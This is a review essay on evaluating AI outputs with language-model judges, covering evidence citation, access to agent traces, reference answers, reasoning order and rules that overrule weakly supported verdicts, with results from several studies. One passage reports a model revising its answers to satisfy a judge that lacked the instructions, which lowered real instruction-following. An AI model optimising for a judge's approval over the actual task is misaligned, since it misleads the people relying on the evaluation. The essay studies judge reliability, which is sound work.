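In their running example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. Three parts of SAURON handle it:

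- The investigator, a language model, searches both sources and proposes claims, each with a location. It finds a total of $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data that the agent retrieved.
- The evidence verifier fetches the content at each location and checks the claim against it. A program compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model checks it and sees only the claim and the cited passage. The verifier returns rejected claims to the investigator with a reason.
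- The verdict finaliser accepts the investigator's verdict only if the verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so it accepts "not met".

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the eight models they tried, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 at detecting criteria the agent had not met. The best rival system, Gandalf, reached 0.92. Gandalf can't read the trace and gathers evidence differently, so we can't tell from the gap what the checking contributes.

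The ablation is more useful. The researchers changed one part of SAURON at a time and compared the results on 860 decisions. Of these, 506 came from the original criteria, and the other 354 came from logs in which they had planted a fault or from clean copies of those logs.

| Version of SAURON | Change in F1 | Cost compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | (0.96) | 100% |
| No model check of interpretive claims | −0.03 | 66% |
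| No program check of exact claims (the model checks them) | 0.00 | 101% |
| No claim checks of either kind | −0.03 | 60% |
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 100% |
| Whole trace in the prompt, with no searching | +0.01 | 303% |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 163% |

Removing all the claim checks lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Removing only the model's check lowered F1 by the same amount, so the program's check added nothing by itself. Exact claims were fairly rare in this sample, and the checking model handled them well when the program didn't. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that strong models seldom invent quotations but often claim more than the quoted passage supports.

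The published ablation gives no standard errors, but we can estimate the number of errors from its F1 scores. If about 300 of the 860 decisions should have been "not met", an F1 of 0.96 corresponds to about 24 errors and an F1 of 0.93 to about 42, so the checks would have prevented about 18. The 506 original criteria come from only 20 tasks, so some of these errors may share a cause, which makes the estimate less certain than it would be if the 860 decisions were independent.

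Every version in the table had to cite evidence. Even without the claim checks, the investigator had to give a location for each claim, the system confirmed that the location existed, and the finaliser compared the verdict with the claims. The ablation therefore measures the value of checking citations, but it can't show what citing itself contributes.

Checking that sources support an answer's statements doesn't always make the answer more accurate. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system in which a small model (8 billion parameters) writes answers with citations, a task related to judging but not the same. Removing this check had a negligible effect on how many answers were correct, but removing the stage that selects supporting evidence reduced correctness substantially.

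### Having the evidence and citing it

Requiring a judge to cite lines from a log can help if it makes the judge look at the right line or drop a claim that no line supports, but it gives the judge no information beyond what it has already read. Showing the judge the log supplies facts that it couldn't work out on its own. For example, a judge that sees only line 5 of the refund log, in which the agent tells the customer that the limit is $50, can't tell whether the refund came before or after that message, even if it quotes the line accurately.

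In SAURON's ablation, removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, five times as much as removing the claim checks. Sanayei and colleagues also gave the trace to Autorubric, a simpler judge that normally sees only the agent's final reply. They tested it on 637 pairs of logs, each with a faulty and a clean version. With the trace, Autorubric caught 84% of the faults instead of 51%, and its false alarms fell from 68% to 13%. Many of the faults were visible only in the trace, so the test favours judges that can read it. SAURON caught 97% of the faults with 2% false alarms, so a judge can still miss faults when it has the evidence.

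Kumar and colleagues devoted most of their paper to the effect of giving judges access to the source passages. In one example, a chatbot received three passages about building costs. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the chatbot replied that the passages didn't say, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, because the answer was well written and suitably cautious. The same judge spotted the error once it could read the passages.

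They also had three judges decide whether 1,100 factual claims were supported, with and without each claim's source document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, little better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The cheapest judge did far better with the documents than the most expensive judge did without them, although the most expensive one cost at least ten times as much.

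A judge without the evidence can make answers worse if a system acts on its verdicts. In another experiment, a judge reviewed answers without seeing the instructions those answers had to follow, and a model then revised its answers to satisfy the judge. The share of instructions satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

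Giving a judge more text does not always help, however. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source document from a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. It also found more of the real errors, mainly because it complained about more of the text it was judging.

A judge may do almost as well with a small part of the right source as with all of it. Kumar and colleagues used a program to select the three sentences closest to each statement, which together made up 11% of the source, and hid the rest from the judge. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full text. Its false complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. A judge required to cite evidence would have to choose the sentences itself, which this test did not measure.

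### Reference answers

Some judges receive a reference answer to compare with the text they are judging. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, with corrected answers. Experts then marked 1,200 answers by AI models as right or wrong.

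The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer itself | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Writing its own reference helped GPT-4o a little on questions it could answer and may have hurt on those it couldn't, which is where the expert's answer helped most. A self-written reference gives a judge more text but no outside information, and a quotation the judge chooses has the same limitation.

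A faulty reference can be worse than none. The researchers made some of the experts' answers wrong and gave them to judges as references for questions GPT-4o could answer. Across five judges, agreement with the experts was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 without a reference. Unedited references can be faulty too. Of 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

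Even a correct reference can make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in summaries of news articles. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 when it had only the article to 0.618 when it also had a good human-written summary as a reference. The share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The judge probably treated facts missing from the reference as errors, although two good summaries can include different facts. On questions with a single right answer, adding a reference raised balanced accuracy by 0.051.

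### Evidence the judge didn't need

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge reliable new evidence and found no improvement. The judge had to decide whether mathematical statements in ordinary language meant the same as their translations into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's software could supply facts about a translation, for example that it has a counterexample.

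The judge's accuracy was 0.845 without these facts and 0.840 with them. The facts were good evidence, since 45 of the 47 translations they showed to be false or contradictory were unfaithful according to the reference labels. But most bad translations are true, consistent statements about the wrong thing, and no counterexample exposes them. The judge had also already rejected 40 of the 47. Only five of the other seven were labeled unfaithful, so the facts could have corrected at most five of the judge's 1,487 verdicts.

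Strong judges of short texts may likewise notice the decisive line almost every time without being told to quote it, in which case the instruction will correct few verdicts. The requirement could help more when the text is long or the judge is weak.

### Disagreements about the criterion

Better evidence also can't settle a dispute about what a criterion means. SAURON, using GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. Sanayei and colleagues read all 65 and sorted them by cause.

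| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| SAURON read a requirement more strictly than the annotators | 34 |
| SAURON read a prohibition more broadly than the annotators | 14 |
| SAURON read a requirement more leniently | 6 |
| SAURON misunderstood a criterion, or applied one whose condition never arose | 5 |
| They agreed on the facts but recorded the verdict in opposite ways | 3 |
| SAURON ran out of budget | 2 |
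| SAURON missed a violation | 1 |

In all but the last three cases, the dispute was about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. One criterion required the agent's report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "next billing May 22". SAURON answered "not met" because the year was missing, and the annotators answered "met". Another criterion required a report to state debt payments of $2,040, and the report listed payments of $1,470 and $570, which add up to that amount. SAURON accepted the report and the annotators did not, but here too both sides could quote the same words to support their verdict.

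SAURON's own developers sorted these cases, and an outsider might have sorted some differently. The system had also checked its evidence before answering, so we should expect few mistakes about evidence to remain. A judge without those checks would probably make more.

SAURON wrongly rejected 44 criteria and wrongly accepted 21, and this strictness probably has more to do with the model or the wording of the criteria than with SAURON's evidence rules. Those rules could make a judge too strict, because SAURON can answer "met" only if it has verified evidence and answers "not met" if it runs out of budget. But Gandalf, which uses the same model without SAURON's verification step, had a similar balance of errors, with 78 criteria wrongly rejected and 43 wrongly accepted. For a judge this accurate, stating in the criteria whether a date needs a year would probably prevent more disagreements than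 another check of the evidence.

### What else changes when a judge has to cite

Requiring evidence usually brings other changes, any of which could affect accuracy. The most obvious is that the judge writes more. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per essay, prompt and answer combined, while a plain request for a score used about 1,400. Longer answers let a language model do more reasoning, so a judge might improve even if its quotations were useless.

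Extra writing or computation doesn't always help, though. Kumar and colleagues told a judge to restate a document in its own words before looking for errors in a summary of it. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. Restating the rubric instead, at similar length, lowered it to about 0.645. SAURON cost 63% more when it investigated every criterion separately, and its F1 fell by 0.01.

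Systems that ask for evidence also tend to use finer criteria. Both versions of RULERS used the same kind of checklist, so this doesn't explain the small gain from evidence there, but it does make comparisons between whole systems hard to interpret. When Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with simpler judges, they calibrated all of them on the same 200 texts, but RULERS gave the calibration model several trait scores per text, while each of the other judges gave it only one. A checklist alone made little difference in the same comparison. CheckEval, which turns criteria into checklist questions and requires no quotations, reached 0.463 on ASAP 2.0 before calibration, compared with 0.458 for a plain request for a score.

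Some systems add rules for handling poor evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a program discards any quotation that doesn't match its source, and the system abstains if no supported finding is left. Comparing such a system with an ordinary judge would measure the combined effect of quoting, checking and abstaining.

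A cleaner experiment would use one judge, one set of criteria and the same numbered texts throughout, and vary only the instructions:

| Instruction to the judge | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict | |
| Give a verdict and an explanation without quotations | The effect of writing more |
| Give a verdict and an equally long explanation with quotations | The effect of citing |
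| The same, with a check that returns unsupported quotations for another attempt | The effect of checking |

The experimenters would need to keep the verdict in the same position. If citing changed 6% of the verdicts and corrected two for every one it made wrong, accuracy would rise by two percentage points. A paired comparison would need about 1,200 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

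## Does listing the evidence first change the verdict?

A language model writes its answer in order, so a judge's quotations can affect its verdict only if they come first. This is the main reason to ask for evidence before the verdict, but a badly chosen quotation can mislead the judge. A judge that first copies line 3 of the refund log, which mentions a limit but not the amount, may then answer "met" because of that line.

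In older models, giving reasons first could change the score a lot. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had several GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems) and give reasons either before or after the score. One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although its reasons were similar. A later version of GPT-4 gave almost the same average either way (7.54 and 7.69). Chen and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human ones, so we can't tell which order was more accurate.

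When a model reasons before it answers, we can infer less from the order of its written answer, because it may settle on a verdict before it starts to list evidence. A judge that gives its verdict first can also reverse it later. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested openly available judges, such as Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of answers. The judges opened with one choice and then reasoned their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge.

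### Reasoning before the score

Most experiments on order test explanations in the judge's own words, not quotations. The broadest is Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues' *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which compares models with human annotators on 20 datasets covering grammar, translation, safety and other qualities. The researchers prompted 11 models to answer without explaining, then nine of them to reason step by step before answering. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models on some datasets but didn't reliably improve agreement with people. The correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's scores and human scores for English–German translations rose from 0.08 to 0.18. When Llama 3.1 70B judged the safety of chatbot replies, its agreement with experts was already worse than chance and fell from a kappa of −0.13 to −0.26.

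Reasoning seems to help less when the criteria are clear. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5, with and without reasoning first. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores.

| What the judge received | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
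| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| A reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

With full instructions, reasoning made almost no difference. Removing the criteria lowered the correlation much more than removing the reasoning did.

The type of task also matters. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

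The accuracy of more recent models seems to depend less on how much they reason. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), ten reasoning models judged 600 answers to difficult exam questions. Reducing the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. But the judges also received the correct answers, which made the task easy, and they averaged 96.5% accuracy. For 553 of the 600 items, the reference label was the verdict that at least 90% of the judge designs had returned, which would also hide differences between the designs.

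A longer prompt in the same study, with detailed rules, examples and a step-by-step procedure, barely changed accuracy but changed the type of error. Wrongly accepted answers fell from 81% of all errors to 52%. Instructing a judge to work more carefully may therefore make it stricter without making it more accurate.

### Explanations after the score

Direct comparisons have shown no consistent advantage to having an AI judge explain its score before giving it rather than after. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's ratings were not significantly better or worse when it explained them afterwards. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed more with human annotators when it gave the score first. Scoring first also let the researchers drop the explanation, which cut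 the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested two small AI judges on medical and scientific answers. They compared having each judge write a critique before its verdict, write one after it, or give only a verdict. The judges were most accurate in five of eight settings when they gave the verdict before the critique. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it.

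This result is harder to interpret because the reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger AI models, not from people, and because a critique written after the verdict can't have influenced it. Any advantage over giving the verdict alone must therefore come from something else, such as the effect of telling the judge that it will have to explain its verdict. Putting the critique after the verdict rather than before it also made the judges more willing to say that an answer met a criterion. They correctly identified more of the met criteria but fewer of the failed ones.

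Explanations may still make weaker judges more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether a judge that scored one answer higher than another would also prefer it in a direct comparison. Most judges were less consistent when they didn't give an explanation before the verdict, although on difficult items a few of the strongest were equally or slightly more consistent.

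### Exact evidence before a choice

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested an instruction closer to an evidence requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged which answer was better in 1,500 pairs, and Singh compared their choices with human preferences. The ordinary prompt asked the judge to explain its reasoning and then choose. Another prompt asked it to identify criteria and exact evidence from both answers before choosing. In the other two versions, the judge wrote down the evidence in one or two requests, then chose in a new request without seeing the original answers.

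| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then choice | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Exact evidence, then choice | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Choice from the written evidence alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Choice from separate assessments of each answer | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Asking for exact evidence made almost no difference. The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.3 to +1.7 points for Claude and from −1.1 to +0.7 for GPT-5, so a gain of more than about two points is unlikely on this material. The ordinary prompt also put reasoning before the choice, and both models could reason before writing anything. The comparison therefore measures the effect of listing evidence, but not whether it matters if the evidence comes before or after the verdict. The RULERS ablation doesn't measure the effect of order either, because its instructions ask for the ratings first.

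When the judges had to decide from their written evidence alone, with the answers hidden, their agreement with people fell by 4 to 6 points compared with the version that listed evidence but kept the answers in view. They also contradicted themselves more often when Singh swapped the order of the two answers. Claude did so on 18.9% of pairs when it saw only the written evidence, compared with 10.9% under the ordinary prompt. Hiding the answers is a likely cause, because the judge's notes can leave out details that matter to the choice, but the procedure also added a second request, which may have contributed.

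### Claims with evidence on both sides

Listing evidence should help most when a judge tends to ignore one side of it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu tested this on claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset in which annotators collected the evidence about each claim. The judge could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting".

One claim was "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen in the body). According to the evidence, this is false for healthy people, but prolonged use of N-95 masks could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting". A panel of three judges answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

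Xu then tested four newer judges separately on 150 claims labeled "conflicting". Mistral Small 4 chose one side on 21.3% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. The prompt described "conflicting" in detail, gave three examples of it and told the judges not to answer "refutes" when "conflicting" applied. The judges were also given all the evidence, so a better search would not have helped.

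The same judges also chose a side 9% to 29% of the time on 35 claims where the evidence wasn't conflicting and the right label was "not enough information". On a second dataset, which pairs supporting and refuting sentences from Wikipedia, they chose a side on 24% to 38% of the conflicting claims. The judges' ranking also changed, with gpt-oss-120b going from the highest rate to the lowest. Some of the Wikipedia pairs come from before and after an edit to the same article, so choosing the newer sentence may have been correct.

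Majority voting and confidence scores helped only a little. The panel of three chose one side on 28 of the 150 AVeriTeC claims. In 13 of the 27 cases with complete votes, two judges outvoted one that declined to take a side. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it chose correctly, too small a gap for a confidence threshold to separate wrong choices from correct ones well.

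### Listing both sides first

In the main intervention, the judge first listed the evidence for and against each claim, without giving a verdict. It then received the claim, the evidence and its own list in a new conversation, along with the usual instructions. The table covers the conflicting claims for which a judge gave a usable answer both times, 148 to 150 per judge. The number of newly one-sided verdicts can be calculated from the other counts.

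| Judge | One-sided verdicts without a list | No longer one-sided | Newly one-sided | One-sided verdicts with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 (29.3%) | 24 | 7 | 27 (18.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 (30.2%) | 20 | 8 | 33 (22.1%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 (48.3%) | 30 | 16 | 58 (38.9%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 (21.6%) | 14 | 19 | 37 (25.0%) |

The drops for the first three judges are statistically clear, but the rise for Mistral could be due to chance. *Cherry-pick Override* describes the failure as halved, which roughly fits the 42% to 55% of one-sided verdicts that changed. But that range leaves out claims where a judge became one-sided only after listing the evidence. Counting those, the net reduction was 39% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 27% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 19% for gpt-oss-120b.

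Some verdicts might have changed even without listing the evidence first. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. On conflicting claims, 48.3% of verdicts were one-sided with one service and 38.8% with the other. This gap is as large as the improvement from listing evidence. Xu didn't repeat each condition, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between runs.

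The baseline prompt already required one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and the models' hidden reasoning was switched off or kept to a minimum. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a separate list of evidence for and against, not the effect of moving evidence from after the verdict to before it. The list might help less when a judge reasons at length before answering.

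Listing the evidence first also led some models to mislabel more one-sided evidence as "conflicting". Xu included 100 claims whose evidence pointed only one way. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly labeled 9 of them "conflicting" without a list and 20 with one, an increase of 11, while the list removed 17 one-sided verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 5, the list removed 12 one-sided verdicts and added 3 false "conflicting" labels. For gpt-oss-120b, it removed 14 one-sided verdicts with no measured increase in false "conflicting" labels.

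Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common claims with conflicting evidence are. They made up more than half of the test sample but only 38 of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development set, compared with 427 whose evidence pointed one way. If GPT-5.6 Terra's error rates held on those 500 claims, listing evidence first would remove about 4 one-sided verdicts and add about 47 false "conflicting" labels. Its overall accuracy would probably fall, unless most of the verdicts those labels replaced were already wrong.

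Xu also had a separate model divide each claim into parts and check the evidence for each part. If the evidence for any part was mixed, a program changed the panel's one-sided verdict to "conflicting". This reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also reduced the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 65%. For example, the program overruled a correct verdict that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, because the model found mixed evidence on a minor point.

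### When judges overrule their own lists

Many of the remaining one-sided verdicts went against evidence that the judge had just written down. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence in 18 of its 27 remaining cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. Both typically listed two such items. Opposing evidence was less common in the lists from gpt-oss-120b (27 of 58) and Mistral Small 4 (13 of 37). A better list might help those two, but the stronger judges' main problem was how they used the evidence they had listed.

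A separate test gave similar results. Xu started a new conversation with each judge and asked only whether the evidence included substantial material both for and against the claim. The judge had to copy an exact passage for each side, and a side without a passage didn't count. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly chosen one side, they reported evidence on both sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

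Xu decided in advance to trust this test only if a judge found both sides in at least 70% of the claims it had correctly called "conflicting". Two judges met that threshold. The other two reached only 56% and 54%, so their results don't count. The test shows that the two judges that passed could find the opposing passages when asked. It doesn't show that they had noticed those passages while reaching the original verdict, because the new question told them what to look for. It also doesn't show what the verdict depended on, which would need something like a removal test.

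Xu found that the probabilities gpt-oss-120b gave to each possible verdict were almost useless for detecting uncertainty. Across 279 answers, the model never gave its chosen verdict a probability below 0.99998. In the 57 cases where it wrongly chose one side of a conflicting claim, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely tokens. The model had already reached its conclusion in its written reasoning, and the verdict only repeated it.

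Reading the probabilities before the model has written anything causes a different problem. Villuri and colleagues did this with judges choosing between two answers. On 924 pairs, the judge didn't open with a choice, so the researchers inferred one from the probabilities. The inferred choice mostly reflected which answer came first. It changed 89.7% of the time when they swapped the two answers, compared with 47.5% for the choice the judge gave when allowed to finish writing.

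### Wording the labels

The description of the labels had a larger effect than the list of evidence. Xu compared the full prompt with two shorter ones. The first kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to choose a side, but dropped the examples and the detailed conditions for using the label. The second gave only the four labels with a brief explanation of each. The table shows how often the judges chose one side of a conflicting claim.

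| Judge | Full prompt | Definition and instruction | Labels with brief explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 34% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 62% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 47% | 59% |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the full prompt prevented 51 one-sided verdicts that the shortest prompt produced, three times as many as listing the evidence did. The two proprietary judges did nearly as well without the examples, but the two open-weight judges needed them. As in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, clear criteria mattered more than additional reasoning.

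*Cherry-pick Override* states in one passage that false "conflicting" labels were rarer with the shortest prompt, and in another that they were rarer with the full one. The first statement is more plausible because it fits the way the paper's table reports the other changes. If it is correct, the full prompt added 9 false labels for GPT-5.6 Terra while preventing 51 one-sided verdicts, which is still a much better ratio than 11 added for 17 prevented.

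### Were the one-sided verdicts wrong?

All of these error rates depend on the dataset's labels, and people find the "conflicting" label difficult to apply. AVeriTeC's annotators reached a kappa of 0.619 across all four labels, but there is no separate figure for "conflicting". Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial round, in which two people used written guidelines to label the same 20 claims. They agreed on 10 (kappa 0.349). One reviewer kept the "conflicting" label on three claims and the other kept it on two different claims.

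Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many of the dataset's labels are wrong, but they suggest that some of the judges' one-sided verdicts may be reasonable. A careful person could call the face-mask claim refuted because a possible rise in carbon dioxide among lung patients doesn't show that masks cause hypoxia in general. A judge that lists the evidence about lung patients and still answers "refutes" may have ignored that evidence or treated it as too weak to matter.

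## What happens when verdicts with weak evidence are overruled?

The strictest way to require evidence is to have a program check the evidence behind each verdict and replace any verdict whose evidence fails a rule. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether an AI agent has met a requirement. If the judge answers "satisfied" or "violated" without citing a valid record, the program changes the answer to "unknown".

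In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) recorded each verdict before and after applying rules that overrule verdicts with weak evidence. They then counted how many wrong and how many correct verdicts the rules removed.

### Four rules for accepting a verdict

Their judge, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, reads a claim and up to eight passages. It answers "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". It also reports whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, how confident it is about that, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. A program then applies four rules:

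- The stance rule accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- The coverage rule accepts "supported" only if the judge reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- The conflict rule requires the verdict "conflicting evidence" when the judge marked passages on both sides, and rejects that verdict when it didn't.
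- The attribution review applies to claims with words such as "said", "announced" or "according to". A second request to the model asks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when.

If a verdict fails a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information".

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge received a passage stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it gave "supported" as its verdict. Because the judge had marked no passage as supporting the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule correctly rejected "supported", but the new verdict was also wrong because the passage refuted the claim.

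The stance, coverage and conflict rules compare one part of the judge's answer with another, without checking either against the passages. They can therefore detect an inconsistent answer, but not a misreading that the judge reports consistently.

### Results on 293 claims

Pavlíček and colleagues used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a sequel with claims written to be difficult) and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC. In the main test, the system searched small collections containing only evidence that the datasets' annotators had chosen, so the judge nearly always had the evidence it needed. The rules overruled 24 verdicts.

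| Rule | Verdicts overruled | Had been right | Became right | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All four | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. It rose by one on FEVER, stayed the same on FEVER 2.0 and fell from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC. Answering "refuted" to every AVeriTeC claim in the sample would have given 66 correct verdicts.

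The attribution review caused most of the loss. Two of the seven correct verdicts it removed weren't about attributed statements. One was on a claim that the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county "had been declared" by a certain date. The other was on a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", which the program reviewed because it misidentified "states" as a verb. In other cases, the judge had correctly refuted a claim because it came from a satirical website, but the review required an explicit denial. With only the other three rules, AVeriTeC would have had 72 correct verdicts, one more than with no rules.

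In the main test, the rules spoiled ten verdicts and corrected five. That difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.30 on a sign test), so the test doesn't prove that the rules do harm overall. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have biased the results in either direction.

The accuracy score alone would have hidden the rules' effect. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" even though the judge had the complete evidence for a claim labelled "supported" or "refuted". The judge abstained in 15 of these cases, and the rules overruled it in the other 18. Someone who saw only the final answers might have blamed the judge for all 33 and tried to make it less cautious.

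### Ten judges on the same evidence

To check whether the problem was specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten openly available judges identical passages for the same 293 claims. This test used the stance, coverage and conflict rules but not the attribution review. The table shows five of the judges and the total for all ten.

| Judge | Verdicts overruled | Had been right | Became right | Wrong either way | Net change |
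|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 2 | 6 | 9 | +4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23 | 17 | 2 | 4 | −15 |
| All ten judges | 114 | 57 | 22 | 35 | −35 |

The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts for seven judges, raised it for two and left it unchanged for one. Muse Glimmer's number fell the most because it often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim. The coverage rule alone overruled 15 of its verdicts. But even without Muse Glimmer, the rules removed 40 correct verdicts and created only 20.

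The same rules helped one judge and hurt another because the judges differed in how reliably they filled in the fields that the rules check. A developer who switches to a new judge should therefore measure the rules' effect again. None of the ten judges was among the strongest models available, and better models may fill in the fields more consistently.

### Why removing doubtful verdicts can lower accuracy

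The rules in the main test picked out unreliable verdicts. Only 10 of the 24 overruled verdicts had been right (42%), compared with 220 of all 293 verdicts (75%). Accuracy still fell because the replacement verdict, "not enough information", was right for only five of the 24 claims.

Suppose the rules overrule $n$ verdicts. If $p$ is the share that had been right and $q$ is the share for which abstaining is the right answer, then

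$$\text{change in correct verdicts} = n(q - p) = 24\left(\tfrac{5}{24} - \tfrac{10}{24}\right) = -5$$

A rule therefore has to select verdicts for which abstaining is right more often than the judge was, not just verdicts that are usually wrong.

The condition is easier to meet when there are only two answers. If a program replaces an unsupported "met" with "not met", as SAURON does when verified evidence is lacking, it corrects every one that was wrong. The rule improves accuracy if more than half of the verdicts it overrules are wrong. At the error rate in the main test, it would correct 14 wrong verdicts and reverse 10 correct ones.

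Abstaining also makes more sense if a person then decides the case. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time. Reviewing the 24 verdicts that the rules overruled would produce about 21.6 correct answers instead of the judge's 10, a gain of 11.6. Reviewing 24 verdicts chosen at random would gain only 3.6, about a third as many, because the judge had already got most of them right.

That advantage nearly disappeared when the evidence was harder to find. Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the test using all of Wikipedia for the FEVER claims and large collections of archived web pages for AVeriTeC. This time the rules overruled 37 verdicts. Of these, 20 had been right, 6 became right and 11 were wrong either way. The accuracy before the rules in the right-hand column is calculated from these counts and the final score.

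| | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts that were right before the rules | 75% | 56% |
| Overruled verdicts that had been right | 42% | 54% |
| Gain if a person reviews the overruled verdicts | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Gain if a person reviews as many random verdicts | 3.6 | 12.5 |

With the full collections, the overruled verdicts were almost as accurate as the judge's verdicts overall, so a reviewer would have gained nearly as much by picking cases at random. The 90% figure is only an assumption, and people may do worse on the cases the rules select because some of those claims are hard to interpret.

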